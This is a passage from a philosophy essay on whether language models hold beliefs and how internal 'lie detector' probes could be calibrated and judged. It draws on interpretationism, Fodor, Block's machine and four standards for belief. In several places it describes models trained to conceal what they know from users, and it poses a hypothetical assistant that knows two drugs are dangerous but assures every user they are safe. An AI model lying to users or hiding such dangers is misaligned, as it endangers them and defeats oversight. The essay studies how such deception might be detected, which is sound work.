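The odds that the model believes what it told the user are now 1 to 2, so it probably doesn't.

| | Model believes the claim | Model disbelieves the claim | Odds of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the probe | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| Strong probe reads "false" (0.9 and 0.05) | 45 | 90 | 1 to 2 |
| Weak probe reads "false" (0.6 and 0.4) | 360 | 60 | 6 to 1 |

The strong probe flags 90 of the 100 conversations where the model is insincere and only 45 of the 900 where it is sincere. The weak probe raises so many false alarms that when it flags a conversation, our confidence that the model believes the claim falls only from 90% to about 86%.

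Neither behavioral nor internal evidence automatically overrides the other. If we had also seen the model recommend the same two drugs in many other settings, the odds might have started at 99 to 1, and the strong probe would only have brought them down to 5.5 to 1. We also couldn't count a second probe trained on the same statements as independent evidence, because the two probes would tend to make the same mistakes.

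The model says that the drugs are safe in all 1,000 conversations, including the 100 where it disbelieves this. The figure of 0.9 therefore has to be the rate at which the probe reads "false" when a model says something it disbelieves. Even if a probe recognized false statements very reliably when the model openly rejects them, we would still not know how well it works when the model is lying.

### Where the error rates come from

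To estimate that figure, researchers need examples in which they already know that a model disbelieves what it says. But they want the probe because they usually can't tell. One method is to ask the model a question plainly, ask it again in a situation that gives it a reason to answer differently, and assume that its belief hasn't changed.

Smith and colleagues show how counting a model's false statements as lies can go wrong. They gave Google's Gemini a standing instruction that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit to being anything else, and concluded that the instruction had probably changed what it believed about itself. In another test, the model was given the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its own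 ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. If researchers counted cases like these as lies, they would be measuring how well their probe detects a mixture of lying, sincere error and fiction.

Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. They partly avoided this problem by training 13 models to hide something in their answers while reasoning about it openly in their chains of thought. One of these models writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells the user it has no information about their gender. The researchers discarded any conversation in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief.

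A model might learn to recite such reasoning without believing it, so they also tested some of the models on tasks unlike those in their training. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used feminine forms for the speaker. On such tasks, models of this type built on the newer of two Qwen versions acted 78% of the time on the gender they had been trained to assume. This is better evidence of belief than a single contradictory answer, but it can only expose lies that the model's behavior on other tasks reveals.

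Defenders of the evidential view can reply that we often calibrate instruments without knowing the right answer for certain. People could calibrate the first thermometers on obvious cases, such as ice and boiling water, and later trust a thermometer over someone with a fever who felt cold. Researchers could likewise begin with questions on which a model's answers and choices all agree and it has no apparent reason to lie.

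Researchers could also estimate a probe's errors and the model's beliefs together. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief about a patient from the sixteen answers it gave, and researchers could add a probe's reading as a seventeenth piece of evidence. Medical researchers do something similar when no test for a disease is perfect. With three tests that are each better than guessing and whose errors are independent, they can estimate all the error rates from how often the tests agree. A probe calibrated this way could correct the same kind of evidence that researchers used to calibrate it, so the problem is not a vicious circle.

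This reply works only if the errors are independent and the error rates carry over to the case at hand. A deceptive model may distort all its answers in the same direction, in which case their agreement would not be evidence. The error rates may not carry over either. Cooney and colleagues recalculated the results for one well-known probe and found that it caught 73.2% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. If those rates applied to the drug model, a reading of "false" would move the odds from 9:1 to about 1:8. But the same type of probe did little better than chance on their 13 models.

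We can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that the strong probe's error rates apply to the drug model, and that otherwise the probe's reading is no better than a coin toss. The probability of a "false" reading is then 0.7 if the model disbelieves the claim and 0.275 if it believes it. The odds that the model believes the claim fall to about 3.5 to 1 instead of 1 to 2, so it probably believes what it said.

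Even so, a chance of more than one in five that an assistant is lying about medicines is a good reason to test it further. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they can be useful as one tool among many. The "strong hope" is that lie detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that it does not believe it has some harmful goal. They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong one is far beyond current methods.

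### Whether this is still interpretationism

If internal findings only help us predict behavior, this view is a form of interpretationism and differs from the behavioral view mainly in emphasis. It is less clear what to say if the findings also matter apart from those predictions. Pautz objects that beliefs shouldn't depend on such hidden facts. Suppose that your brain uses an inner language, and that for ten seconds one morning its words for "red" and "green" swap places. Your experiences stay the same, and so does everything you would say or do. Pautz argues that, on Williams's theory, you would have radically mistaken beliefs about color for those ten seconds, and he thinks you clearly wouldn't. The model whose later layers compensate for a "false" reading seems to be in much the same position.

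In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) drops his original theory's requirement that every belief correspond to its own inner state. He now accepts that a creature could have beliefs even if its brain didn't divide up so neatly. The kind of interpretation we need depends on how the creature works, so we interpret sentences if it thinks in something like sentences, or maps if it thinks in something like maps. He still insists that hidden facts matter, and says that even a version of Blockhead with all our conscious experiences would be "as dumb as a toaster".

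The revised theory may not support this. Williams allows different kinds of interpretation to produce the same list of beliefs, and Blockhead has the same evidence as Sally and the same dispositions to act on it. The most rational interpretation of the whole machine might therefore attribute all of Sally's beliefs to it, even though it has none of her inner states. To exclude Blockhead, Williams seems to need a further rule about which kinds of inner organization can support beliefs.

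Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, asks whether relying on structured inner states makes Williams's theory very different from the original interpretationism. He thinks the theory comes close to inferentialism, which holds that a mental symbol gets its content from the inferences it takes part in. He adds that it doesn't matter much what we call it. The reason an internal state has its content is more important. An interpretationist can say that a state is the belief that the drugs are dangerous, provided this is because the best overall interpretation gives it that content. Lewis's later view meets this condition. It allows a probe's reading to outweigh one reply or one schedule, but not most of what models of that kind would do.

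On this view, the two models that respond identically to every prompt could still differ in what they believe, depending on how related models behave. Suppose the model with the "false" reading is an oddity, and the same internal state leads to warnings in thousands of closely related models. Lewis could then treat this model like the defective calculator and say that it disbelieves what it tells everyone. If all the related models compensate in the same way, the state has a different role and there is no reason to call it disbelief.

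The answer therefore depends on which models are of the same kind, and Lewis admits there may be no fact about where one kind ends and another begins. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each of their 13 models instead of reusing probes from the originals, which in Lewis's terms treats every retrained model as a separate kind. But if someone thinks the state would be disbelief even if the best interpretation gave it another content, they are no longer an interpretationist.

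## The view that beliefs are internal representations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that a belief has its content whether or not any interpreter would assign it. His *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* defines the representational theory of mind as the view that attitudes such as belief and desire are relations between an organism and its mental representations. On this view, if you believe that it is raining and your neighbor only hopes so, you both have a mental representation that means it is raining. The two attitudes differ in what the representation does, so yours makes you pick up an umbrella while hers makes her check the window.

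In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor adds that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. Suppose a doctor has one representation meaning that a patient takes warfarin and another meaning that nobody on warfarin should take aspirin. Together they cause a third, meaning that this patient shouldn't take aspirin. Fodor thinks this happens because of how the representations are built, much as a calculator adds by manipulating digits regardless of what they count. In his view, this explains how one thought can follow logically from another even though both are physical events.

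Fodor thought that our basic concepts get their content from informational relations to things in the environment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. Goldstein and Levinstein give his example of the concept of a zebra. A mule with painted stripes can also trigger the concept, but only because zebras do. This is why the concept is about zebras, and the explanation doesn't rely on the principle of charity.

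### Explaining behavior or redescribing it

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version of Fodor's theory against the view that believing something is just having certain dispositions. Their main opponent is Eric Schwitzgebel, who includes dispositions to feel as well as to act. On his account, someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will tend to go there when making a Manhattan and be disappointed to find rye instead. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think their objections also apply to interpretationists, who in their opinion see nothing deep about beliefs either.

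One objection to dispositionalism is that dispositions don't cause anything by themselves. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and we need to know about its structure to explain why the blow broke it. A dispositionalist could reply that the cause is some underlying state of the person. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that it could be a neural state, because nobody has found a type of brain state that corresponds to each belief. They think the only other plausible candidate is a mental representation, and a dispositionalist who accepts that has more or less become a representationalist.

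They also cite a 1950s card-sorting experiment. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, though the two instructions pick out the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group had a more complicated representation of the task, and had to convert "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" each time. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but that only repeats the result.

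In another experiment, people spent some time pointlessly turning knobs and then agreed to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Some were paid $20 for this and others $1, and those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, most people believe they are good, which conflicts with having lied for only a dollar, so these participants resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task really was fun. If that is right, beliefs are states that can conflict, cause discomfort and change as a result, often without the person noticing.

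Some evidence supports Fodor's account of inference. Participants read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to be aware of it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but a brief 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. An association between the two numbers would probably have sped up responses in both directions.

These experiments are good evidence that representations help to produce human behavior, but weaker evidence about what belief is. A dispositionalist can agree that representations cause behavior and still say that the belief is the pattern of behavior they produce. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should identify belief with whatever best explains the facts about it, as chemists identified water with H₂O. But the groups in each experiment behaved differently, so none of the experiments compares people who have the same dispositions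 and different beliefs, and they don't directly show what belief is.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel repeats an earlier objection that if beliefs are stored representations, it is unclear which ones a person has. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already replied that researchers could find out by experiment which beliefs are stored, since people should generally answer faster when they have stored the answer than when they have to infer it.

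Schwitzgebel describes an unclear case in which a mother says her son doesn't smoke marijuana but grows suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks she sort of believes what she says and sort of doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she has two contradictory beliefs, stored separately and used on different occasions. The assistant model might likewise use one representation of the two drugs as dangerous when a pharmacist asks, and another of them as safe when it writes a patient's schedule. A probe that found the first would be right about that representation but would miss the belief behind the schedule.

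But their theory may be too closely tied to human psychology. They define belief partly by the laws that psychologists discover about it, including the discomfort people feel when they meet contrary evidence. On that definition, a language model that calmly changed its answer might not count as having had a belief, and Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, might not either. A representationalist who wants to include them needs a more general account of what beliefs do.

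### Five conditions on representation

Before asking whether anything in a language model is a belief, we can ask whether anything in it is a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

One condition is that the system's states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is true if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. Other philosophers only require the state to make it more likely. A probe roughly measures information in this weaker sense. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. Its probes had a 1.7% error rate, or about one wrong square per board, so the activations must have carried nearly all the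 information about the position.

Fodor also required representations to have causal powers, which researchers test by changing the representations inside a model. When they edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board, its moves changed to fit the edited board, even for some positions that no legal game could reach. Researchers have used similar methods to find representations of grammatical number. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change its representation of "these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become more likely.

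On a stricter version of Fodor's theory, representations must also affect one another as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small model that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. At first it memorized the examples and did badly on new ones. It then learned to place the numbers around a circle and add by moving along it, and later discarded the memorized answers. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 judged whether objects counted as, for example, a mop. Like people's judgments, GPT-4's depended more on an object's material and use than on its original purpose.

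On another theory, representations must mirror the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. When researchers gave GPT-3 examples that matched the names of reddish colors to numerical color codes, it could work out the codes for blues. It could also answer questions about south and west on a grid after seeing examples only of north and east, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned the relations among colors and among directions.

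The remaining condition concerns where the representations came from. Toads have a state that fires when something small and dark moves past. On one theory, it represents such things because detecting them helped the toad's ancestors catch flies. Just as natural selection kept that state, training keeps whatever reduces a language model's errors. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights in a direction that should help. Both processes create a difference between a state that is working normally and one that isn't.

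This evidence is uneven. In the studies of GPT-4's mops and GPT-3's colors, the researchers looked only at what the models said, so the results are behavioral evidence of internal structure. The selection condition is also easy to meet, since every trained network has gone through something like selection. Othello-GPT is more convincing because several kinds of evidence agree. When the researchers left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of training, the model did just as well on those games. But later work suggests that it computes its next move from the board using thousands of narrow rules, which looks less like reasoning than using a few general principles would.

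Goldstein and Levinstein mention this and other negative results, such as models learning "A is B" but then failing to answer questions about "B is A". They also say the conditions come in degrees, and even a Roomba robot vacuum may meet some of them to some extent. They conclude that the case for representation in language models is strong, and much stronger than for the Roomba.

### Why a representation may not be a belief

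Suppose Othello-GPT represents square D3 as black and uses that representation to predict the next move. Does it believe that D3 is black? A person with that belief could use it to win, to lose on purpose to a child, or to describe the position over the phone. Othello-GPT only continues lists of moves. It isn't clear that the model wants anything, or that its representation of D3 could serve more than one purpose.

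Goldstein and Levinstein don't think representation is enough for belief. Even on Fodor's theory, a belief has to work together with desires to produce behavior. They also consider whether a system must somehow mark certain statements as true and rely on those marks when it decides what to say. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards to describe more precisely the role a representation must play to count as a belief.

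So whether language models have beliefs depends partly on whether they have stable dispositions to act. Some evidence suggests that they do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. An older version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had already played the role of the player who responds to the offer. Goldstein and Levinstein think such adjustments suggest that it was using some game theory. Coding agents now carry out much longer plans. However, small changes in wording can make a model behave differently. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether an internal representation can be a belief if it guides what the model does under one wording but not another.

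They do think that representationalists are in a better position than interpretationists to find out, because researchers can see everything inside a language model but have much less behavior to go on than they do for people. This is partly true, but complete access to the activations helps only if we know what role a belief would have to play in the model, and part of that role is guiding action. A representationalist therefore can't ignore behavior. Representationalists disagree with the behavioral view about what it is to have a belief.

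### Block's machine and Peacocke's body

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that no amount of sensible behavior is enough for intelligence, by which he means having any thought or reason at all. His argument relies on the machine now known as Blockhead:

1. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour.
2. A huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To make the replies sound like one person, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
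3. They record all of these conversations and put them in the machine.
4. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it.
5. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

The machine can give a sensible reply to anything anyone says for an hour, and with a longer list it could go on for longer. Block thinks a robot could work this way too, if its senses could register only a finite number of inputs. But the machine only looks things up. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block would still deny that the machine is intelligent if the list had come into existence by accident, because his objection is that its processing is too simple.

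If Block is right, two systems could have the same capacity to respond even though only one of them can think. But he allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. His argument denies that one way of producing sensible behavior counts as thinking, but it doesn't require thinkers to have any particular kind of representation. It also doesn't identify which state of a real model would be the belief that two drugs are safe together.

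In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke describes a different case, in which a normal human body has a radio link in place of a working brain. The link sends signals from the body's eyes and ears to a computer on Mars. Martians have given this computer an enormous but finite list of what a typical human with a given history would do in response to each stimulus. The computer finds the right entry and radios back instructions for the muscles. The body laughs at jokes, avoids traffic and says that it likes its job, but Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs.

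If Peacocke is right, behaving like a person, in the street as well as in conversation, isn't enough for having beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that he is asking about the wrong system. The body would stop doing anything if the link failed, so the dispositions belong to the body and the computer together, and that combined system is much like Block's robot. Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio, which produces sensible replies only because someone at the other end is thinking of them. Likewise, we don't think a phone has opinions about drugs just because it displays a chatbot's answers. So Peacocke's case is a good reason to be careful about which system we are interpreting, but Block's robot is the harder case for interpretationists.

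### How interpretationists can reply

An interpretationist can accept that Block's machine has beliefs. Suppose Rudolfo has been doing your taxes for ten years and a scan then reveals that he works like Block's machine. You might not want to say that he never believed anything about tax law. Block isn't sure what he would say if humans turned out to work like his machine. He grants that, in that case, he would have to call the machine intelligent if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in us.

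This reply preserves the behavioral view, but it means accepting that a system could believe two drugs are dangerous together without anything like reasoning having taken place inside it. The explanation "It said so because it believed it" would still help us predict the machine, but we would learn almost nothing from it about what produced the answer.

Another reply is that no such machine could exist. Block uses some rough numbers to explain the objection. There are perhaps 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are

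(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that can hold a conversation must therefore do something cleverer than look up its replies.

Block answers that he only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right on the constitutive question, since anyone who says that sensible behavior is enough *because* only the right kind of system could produce it has conceded that the kind of system matters. The objection that the machine couldn't actually be built is more useful for the evidential question, because it explains why we can safely ignore lookup tables when we talk to a real chatbot.

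One could also deny that the machine behaves as a thinker would. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. For instance, a list made last year would contain nothing about this morning's news. Block answers that example by pointing out that a castaway who has missed 25 years of news can still think. The programmers could also update the list.

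Finally, interpretationists can add a condition about what goes on inside the system. At a 1978 conference, Dennett replied to an early version of Block's paper by proposing that a system must produce its sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search. In an exponential explosion, each extra step multiplies the work, just as each extra sentence multiplies the number of conversations on Block's list. Language models pass this test easily if the aim is to exclude stored lists. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

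Block says this concedes the argument, because intelligence now depends partly on internal processing. He also doubts that the condition would work. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since our brains may only delay it long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, a smaller version of his machine might pass. A computer that predicted what you would say by simulating each of your neurons might also pass, although Block suspects it wouldn't be thinking either. He admits he hasn't fully argued for this.

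This still seems to be the best of the replies, because it excludes the machine without requiring a separate inner state for every belief. But it concedes that dispositions alone don't determine whether something has beliefs, since Block's machine would have none and a person with the same dispositions would. An interpretationist who accepts this can no longer dismiss an internal finding just because it makes no difference to behavior. They might instead say that internal organization determines whether a system has beliefs at all and, if it does, behavior determines which ones.

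### Two models with identical outputs

We can't infer from Block's machine whether the two assistant models with identical outputs believe the same thing, since neither is a lookup table. Both models output the claim that the drugs are safe, but a probe classifies that claim as false in the second model.

An older argument about perfect actors, which Block also discusses, is more relevant. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. There could also be people who feel no pain but want above all to seem as if they do. They would behave exactly like people who are in pain. Similarly, one model might believe the drugs are safe and want to help, while the other believes they are dangerous and wants above all to seem to believe they are safe. Block thinks arguments of this kind refute attempts to define belief or pain by behavior.

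Whether the second model is such an actor depends on what its "false" state does. If later layers correct the state before it affects anything else, it plays none of the role of a belief, and a representationalist should say that both models believe the drugs are safe. If the state instead leads to a representation of internal bleeding, then to one of the user taking both tablets, and then to a plan to hide the danger, a representationalist would say that the second model believes the drugs are dangerous and lies about it to everyone. The probe reads "false" in both cases, so even on this view its reading isn't enough to establish what the model believes.

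The views discussed so far would describe the second model as follows:

| View | The state is corrected at once | The state leads to a plan to hide the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior settles belief | Same beliefs as the first model | Same beliefs as the first model |
| Behavior settles belief, but lookup tables have none | Same beliefs as the first model | Same beliefs as the first model |
| Lewis's later view | Depends on what the state does in related models | Depends on what these states do in related models |
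| Williams's view | Believes the drugs are safe | Probably believes they are dangerous |
| Representationalism | Believes the drugs are safe | Believes they are dangerous |

The right-hand column is a serious problem for the behavioral view. It is hard to accept that a system believes the drugs are safe if it has worked out that they cause bleeding, foreseen that the user will take them and chosen a reply that hides this. An interpretationist can answer that such a system would act differently in some situation, which is probably true of any model anyone will build. But the two models in the example are stipulated never to behave differently, so the interpretationist has to say that this internal activity isn't deception.

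Intermediate cases are a problem for representationalists. Suppose the "false" state leads to a representation of bleeding but has no further effect. It has more influence than a mistake the model corrects at once, but less than a belief that guides a plan. To say whether the model believes the drugs are dangerous, a representationalist needs to specify how much of a belief's usual role a state has to play.

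## Four standards for calling an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state of a language model as a belief only if it marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and the model relies on it when generating text. Some critics think no state could meet this standard, because language models only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. For example, natural selection favored whatever left the most descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things in the process.

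They also want the state to be useful to researchers, so a state that functioned as a belief but that nobody could decode wouldn't meet their standards. This restriction is sensible for people trying to measure beliefs, though it would be strange in a definition of belief.

### Accuracy

To meet the accuracy standard, a probe's readings of the state must be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain the model's successes. If a model gives good travel advice, this should be partly because it is right about where the cities are. Herrmann and Levinstein see no point in calling the model's internal "true" and "false" states beliefs if those states are mostly wrong and the advice is good anyway.

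Grading a probe is simple if it only says "true" or "false". If it gives probabilities, Herrmann and Levinstein require a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that favors honest forecasts as the Brier score does in their betting scheme. To use the Brier score as a penalty, we count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and square the distance between that number and the probe's probability. Suppose three probes read the same four statements, two of them true and two false:

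| Probe | Readings | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 for the true statements, 0.1 for the false ones | 0.01 |
| Noncommittal | 0.5 for all four | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 1 or 0 every time, with one mistake | 0.25 |

The noncommittal probe is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the statements it rates 50% likely are true. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that calibration isn't enough. A program that always reports a model's average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish a question the model answers reliably from one it gets right by luck. The Brier score penalizes the noncommittal probe for failing to distinguish true statements from false ones. It also penalizes the overconfident probe so heavily for its one mistake that the probe scores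 no better than the noncommittal one, despite being right three times out of four.

Herrmann and Levinstein also want to test probes on settled facts, just as an interpreter of a foreign language starts with simple subjects, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy. This rules out claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", so the test leaves out many of the subjects where we most want to know what a model thinks.

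Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that the model's beliefs be reasonable. Researchers control what a model reads during training, so they could mislead it into false beliefs that are reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that this standard may be more appealing philosophically, but they reject it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. They also think that success comes from true beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are reasonable. They plan to find a reliable way of identifying true beliefs and then extend it to false ones.

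Accuracy isn't enough, because many other properties correlate with truth on settled questions. "Paris is in France" is both true and easy to check online. A probe that had learned to detect whether a claim is easy to check could get a perfect score on a set of such sentences, then label a true but obscure fact about a drug as false. Herrmann and Levinstein found that some accurate probes failed on sentences containing "not".

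### Coherence

A state is coherent if the beliefs we read from it are at least roughly consistent. For probabilities, this means roughly obeying the probability axioms, from which it follows, for example, that

P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If a probe gives "these drugs are safe together" a probability of 0.3, it should give "these drugs are not safe together" a probability of 0.7. It should also give 0.3 to "it is safe to take these drugs together", because rephrasing a claim shouldn't change its probability.

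Herrmann and Levinstein also require the state to be rich, meaning that the same method of reading it has to work on logical combinations of sentences. If it works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and". Testing combinations can reveal errors that testing negations doesn't. For example, a probe with its labels reversed gives 1 − P wherever the right reading is P. Its readings for a claim and its negation still add up to 1. But if the right readings are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.72 for "A and B", the reversed probe gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28. This makes "A and B" more likely than either A or B alone, which is impossible.

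One reason to require coherence is that theories of rational belief generally require it, and a state that helps a model succeed should come somewhat close to fitting those theories. Another is that a measurement shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of how we take it. Coherence also lets us treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a probe classified "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, we wouldn't know what to say the model believed.

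Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities assigned to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

Coherence alone is too weak a standard for calling an internal state a belief. The sentences that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories fit together well, so a probe that tracked truth in those stories could be very coherent without measuring what the model believes about London. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities are consistent. A model that ignores the question and divides its probability equally among the possible answers scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence on this benchmark, although its accuracy is no better than chance.

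Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model's coherence with questions that take two steps, like "Where was the author of *Swann's Way* born?", and with the second step alone, like "Where was Proust born?" They measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole should never be higher. On 31% of the questions, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step.

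When they used the model's own stated confidence instead, the rate fell to 4.9%. It fell because nearly all the stated values were close to 1, and such numbers rarely contradict one another, not because the stated confidence was better.

These results don't settle whether the model's beliefs are incoherent. Matta and colleagues point out that how often a model gives an answer may be a poor measure of its confidence in that answer. Incoherent probe readings may also come from either the model or the probe. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little exact coherence, but the models were generally close to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. That study used simple factual subjects, so its more favorable result may not apply to questions that take several steps.

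### Uniformity

A uniform state represents truth in the same way across subjects, so researchers can use one decoding scheme for all of them. If "true" is up and to the right for statements about cities, it should be for statements about plants too. If a model used the same line for both but reversed its direction for plants, researchers would need two schemes, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count this against uniformity.

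Researchers want probes mainly for questions whose answers they don't know. They can train a probe on capitals and chemical elements, but they can trust its reading on whether two drugs are safe together only if the model represents truth the same way for that subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between having one truth direction for everything and having none even within a narrow subject. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein cite as weak evidence against a single direction for everything.

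How much uniformity researchers find depends on their methods. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes worked better at later layers for sentences with a more complicated logical structure. This makes sense if a model has to judge A and B separately before it can judge "A and B". A researcher who always probed the same layer would find little uniformity. With a theory of which layer to read for each kind of sentence, researchers could have a single method that worked across subjects.

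Uniformity isn't enough either. A model might represent a statement's familiarity the same way whether the statement is about cities, plants or medicines, but a familiar statement can be false.

### Use

To meet the use standard, a state must affect the model's output in the way a belief would. This standard most directly expresses the idea that beliefs guide action. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, researchers take the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push them toward "false". If the model's answers on the subject get worse, it was probably using that state.

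This is much harder to test for beliefs than for grammatical number, where researchers know in advance which word an intervention should make more likely. The effect a belief should have on what a model says depends on what the model is trying to do. More accurate beliefs about drugs will help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two will say very different things. Asking the model whether a statement is true, then changing the supposed truth state and asking again, tests only one way a model might use a belief.

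Many internal states, such as representations of grammatical number, influence what a model writes without being beliefs. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to representations of emotions in language models and finds the strongest evidence for use. The evidence for coherence is partial, and nobody has established uniformity. Accuracy doesn't apply, because an emotion representation can't be right or wrong about the world the way a belief can. An intervention can therefore show that a state affects a model's behavior without showing what kind of state it is.

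### How much is enough, and for how long

All four standards come in degrees. People aren't perfectly coherent, but we still find it useful to say they have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a state meets the standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They don't set a minimum for any standard or say how to compare a state that is accurate but incoherent with one that is coherent but little used. Their account therefore doesn't settle the intermediate cases that trouble representationalists, though those cases may have no definite answer.

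The standards also don't cover how beliefs should change. On the usual Bayesian account, someone who learns E should now give A the probability they previously gave it on the assumption of E, so that P₁(A) = P₀(A | E). Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether anything like this is necessary for belief. They note that philosophers disagree more about rules for changing beliefs than about consistency at one time, and that researchers did not yet have sophisticated ways to track a model's beliefs over time with probes.

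The gap matters because chatbots often change their answers when a user objects. Suppose the assistant model says the drugs are safe together, the user asks if it is sure, and the model then says they are dangerous. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) considers such cases using the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's account, which requires your confidence in a belief to stay high if you learn anything compatible with your other beliefs. If the model met this condition throughout, believed its first answer, took the objection as evidence compatible with everything it believed, and updated correctly, it couldn't now believe the opposite. So at least one of these assumptions is wrong, or the second answer wasn't honest. We can't tell which from the two answers alone, but probe readings from before and after the objection might help.

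### Interpretationism applied to activations

Two of the standards, accuracy and coherence, closely resemble ideas in interpretationism. Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy to the principle of charity, especially Davidson's version. Lewis's version is closer to the requirement of reasonableness, which they reject. They connect coherence to both Davidson and Lewis, who thought that something can have beliefs only if those beliefs largely fit together.

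A probe is a little like a translation manual for activations. A researcher who applies the accuracy standard rejects a probe that implies the model is wrong about Paris, just as Davidson's interpreter rejects a translation that implies the speaker is wrong about the weather. Much of the proposal therefore looks like interpretationism applied to internal states, an approach Lewis and Williams had already taken with people.

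Uniformity doesn't fit interpretationism. If a model acts sensibly on what it has been told about both cities and medicines, an interpretationist has no obvious reason to care whether it represents the two in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity goes against the spirit of theories on which belief needs no internal representation, but they argue that without it, researchers couldn't find a model's beliefs systematically.

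This is a good reason to look for uniform states, but it gives little support to the claim that only uniform states are beliefs. If it were true, a model could come to meet the standard because decoding methods improved, even though the model itself hadn't changed. A representationalist like Fodor couldn't accept that what someone believes depends on the tools other people have for detecting it. Even Dennett thinks a pattern can be real before anyone has found it. So we should treat uniformity as a requirement for measuring beliefs easily, not for having them. Herrmann and Levinstein come close to this view when they say that a model that tracks the truth in a piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

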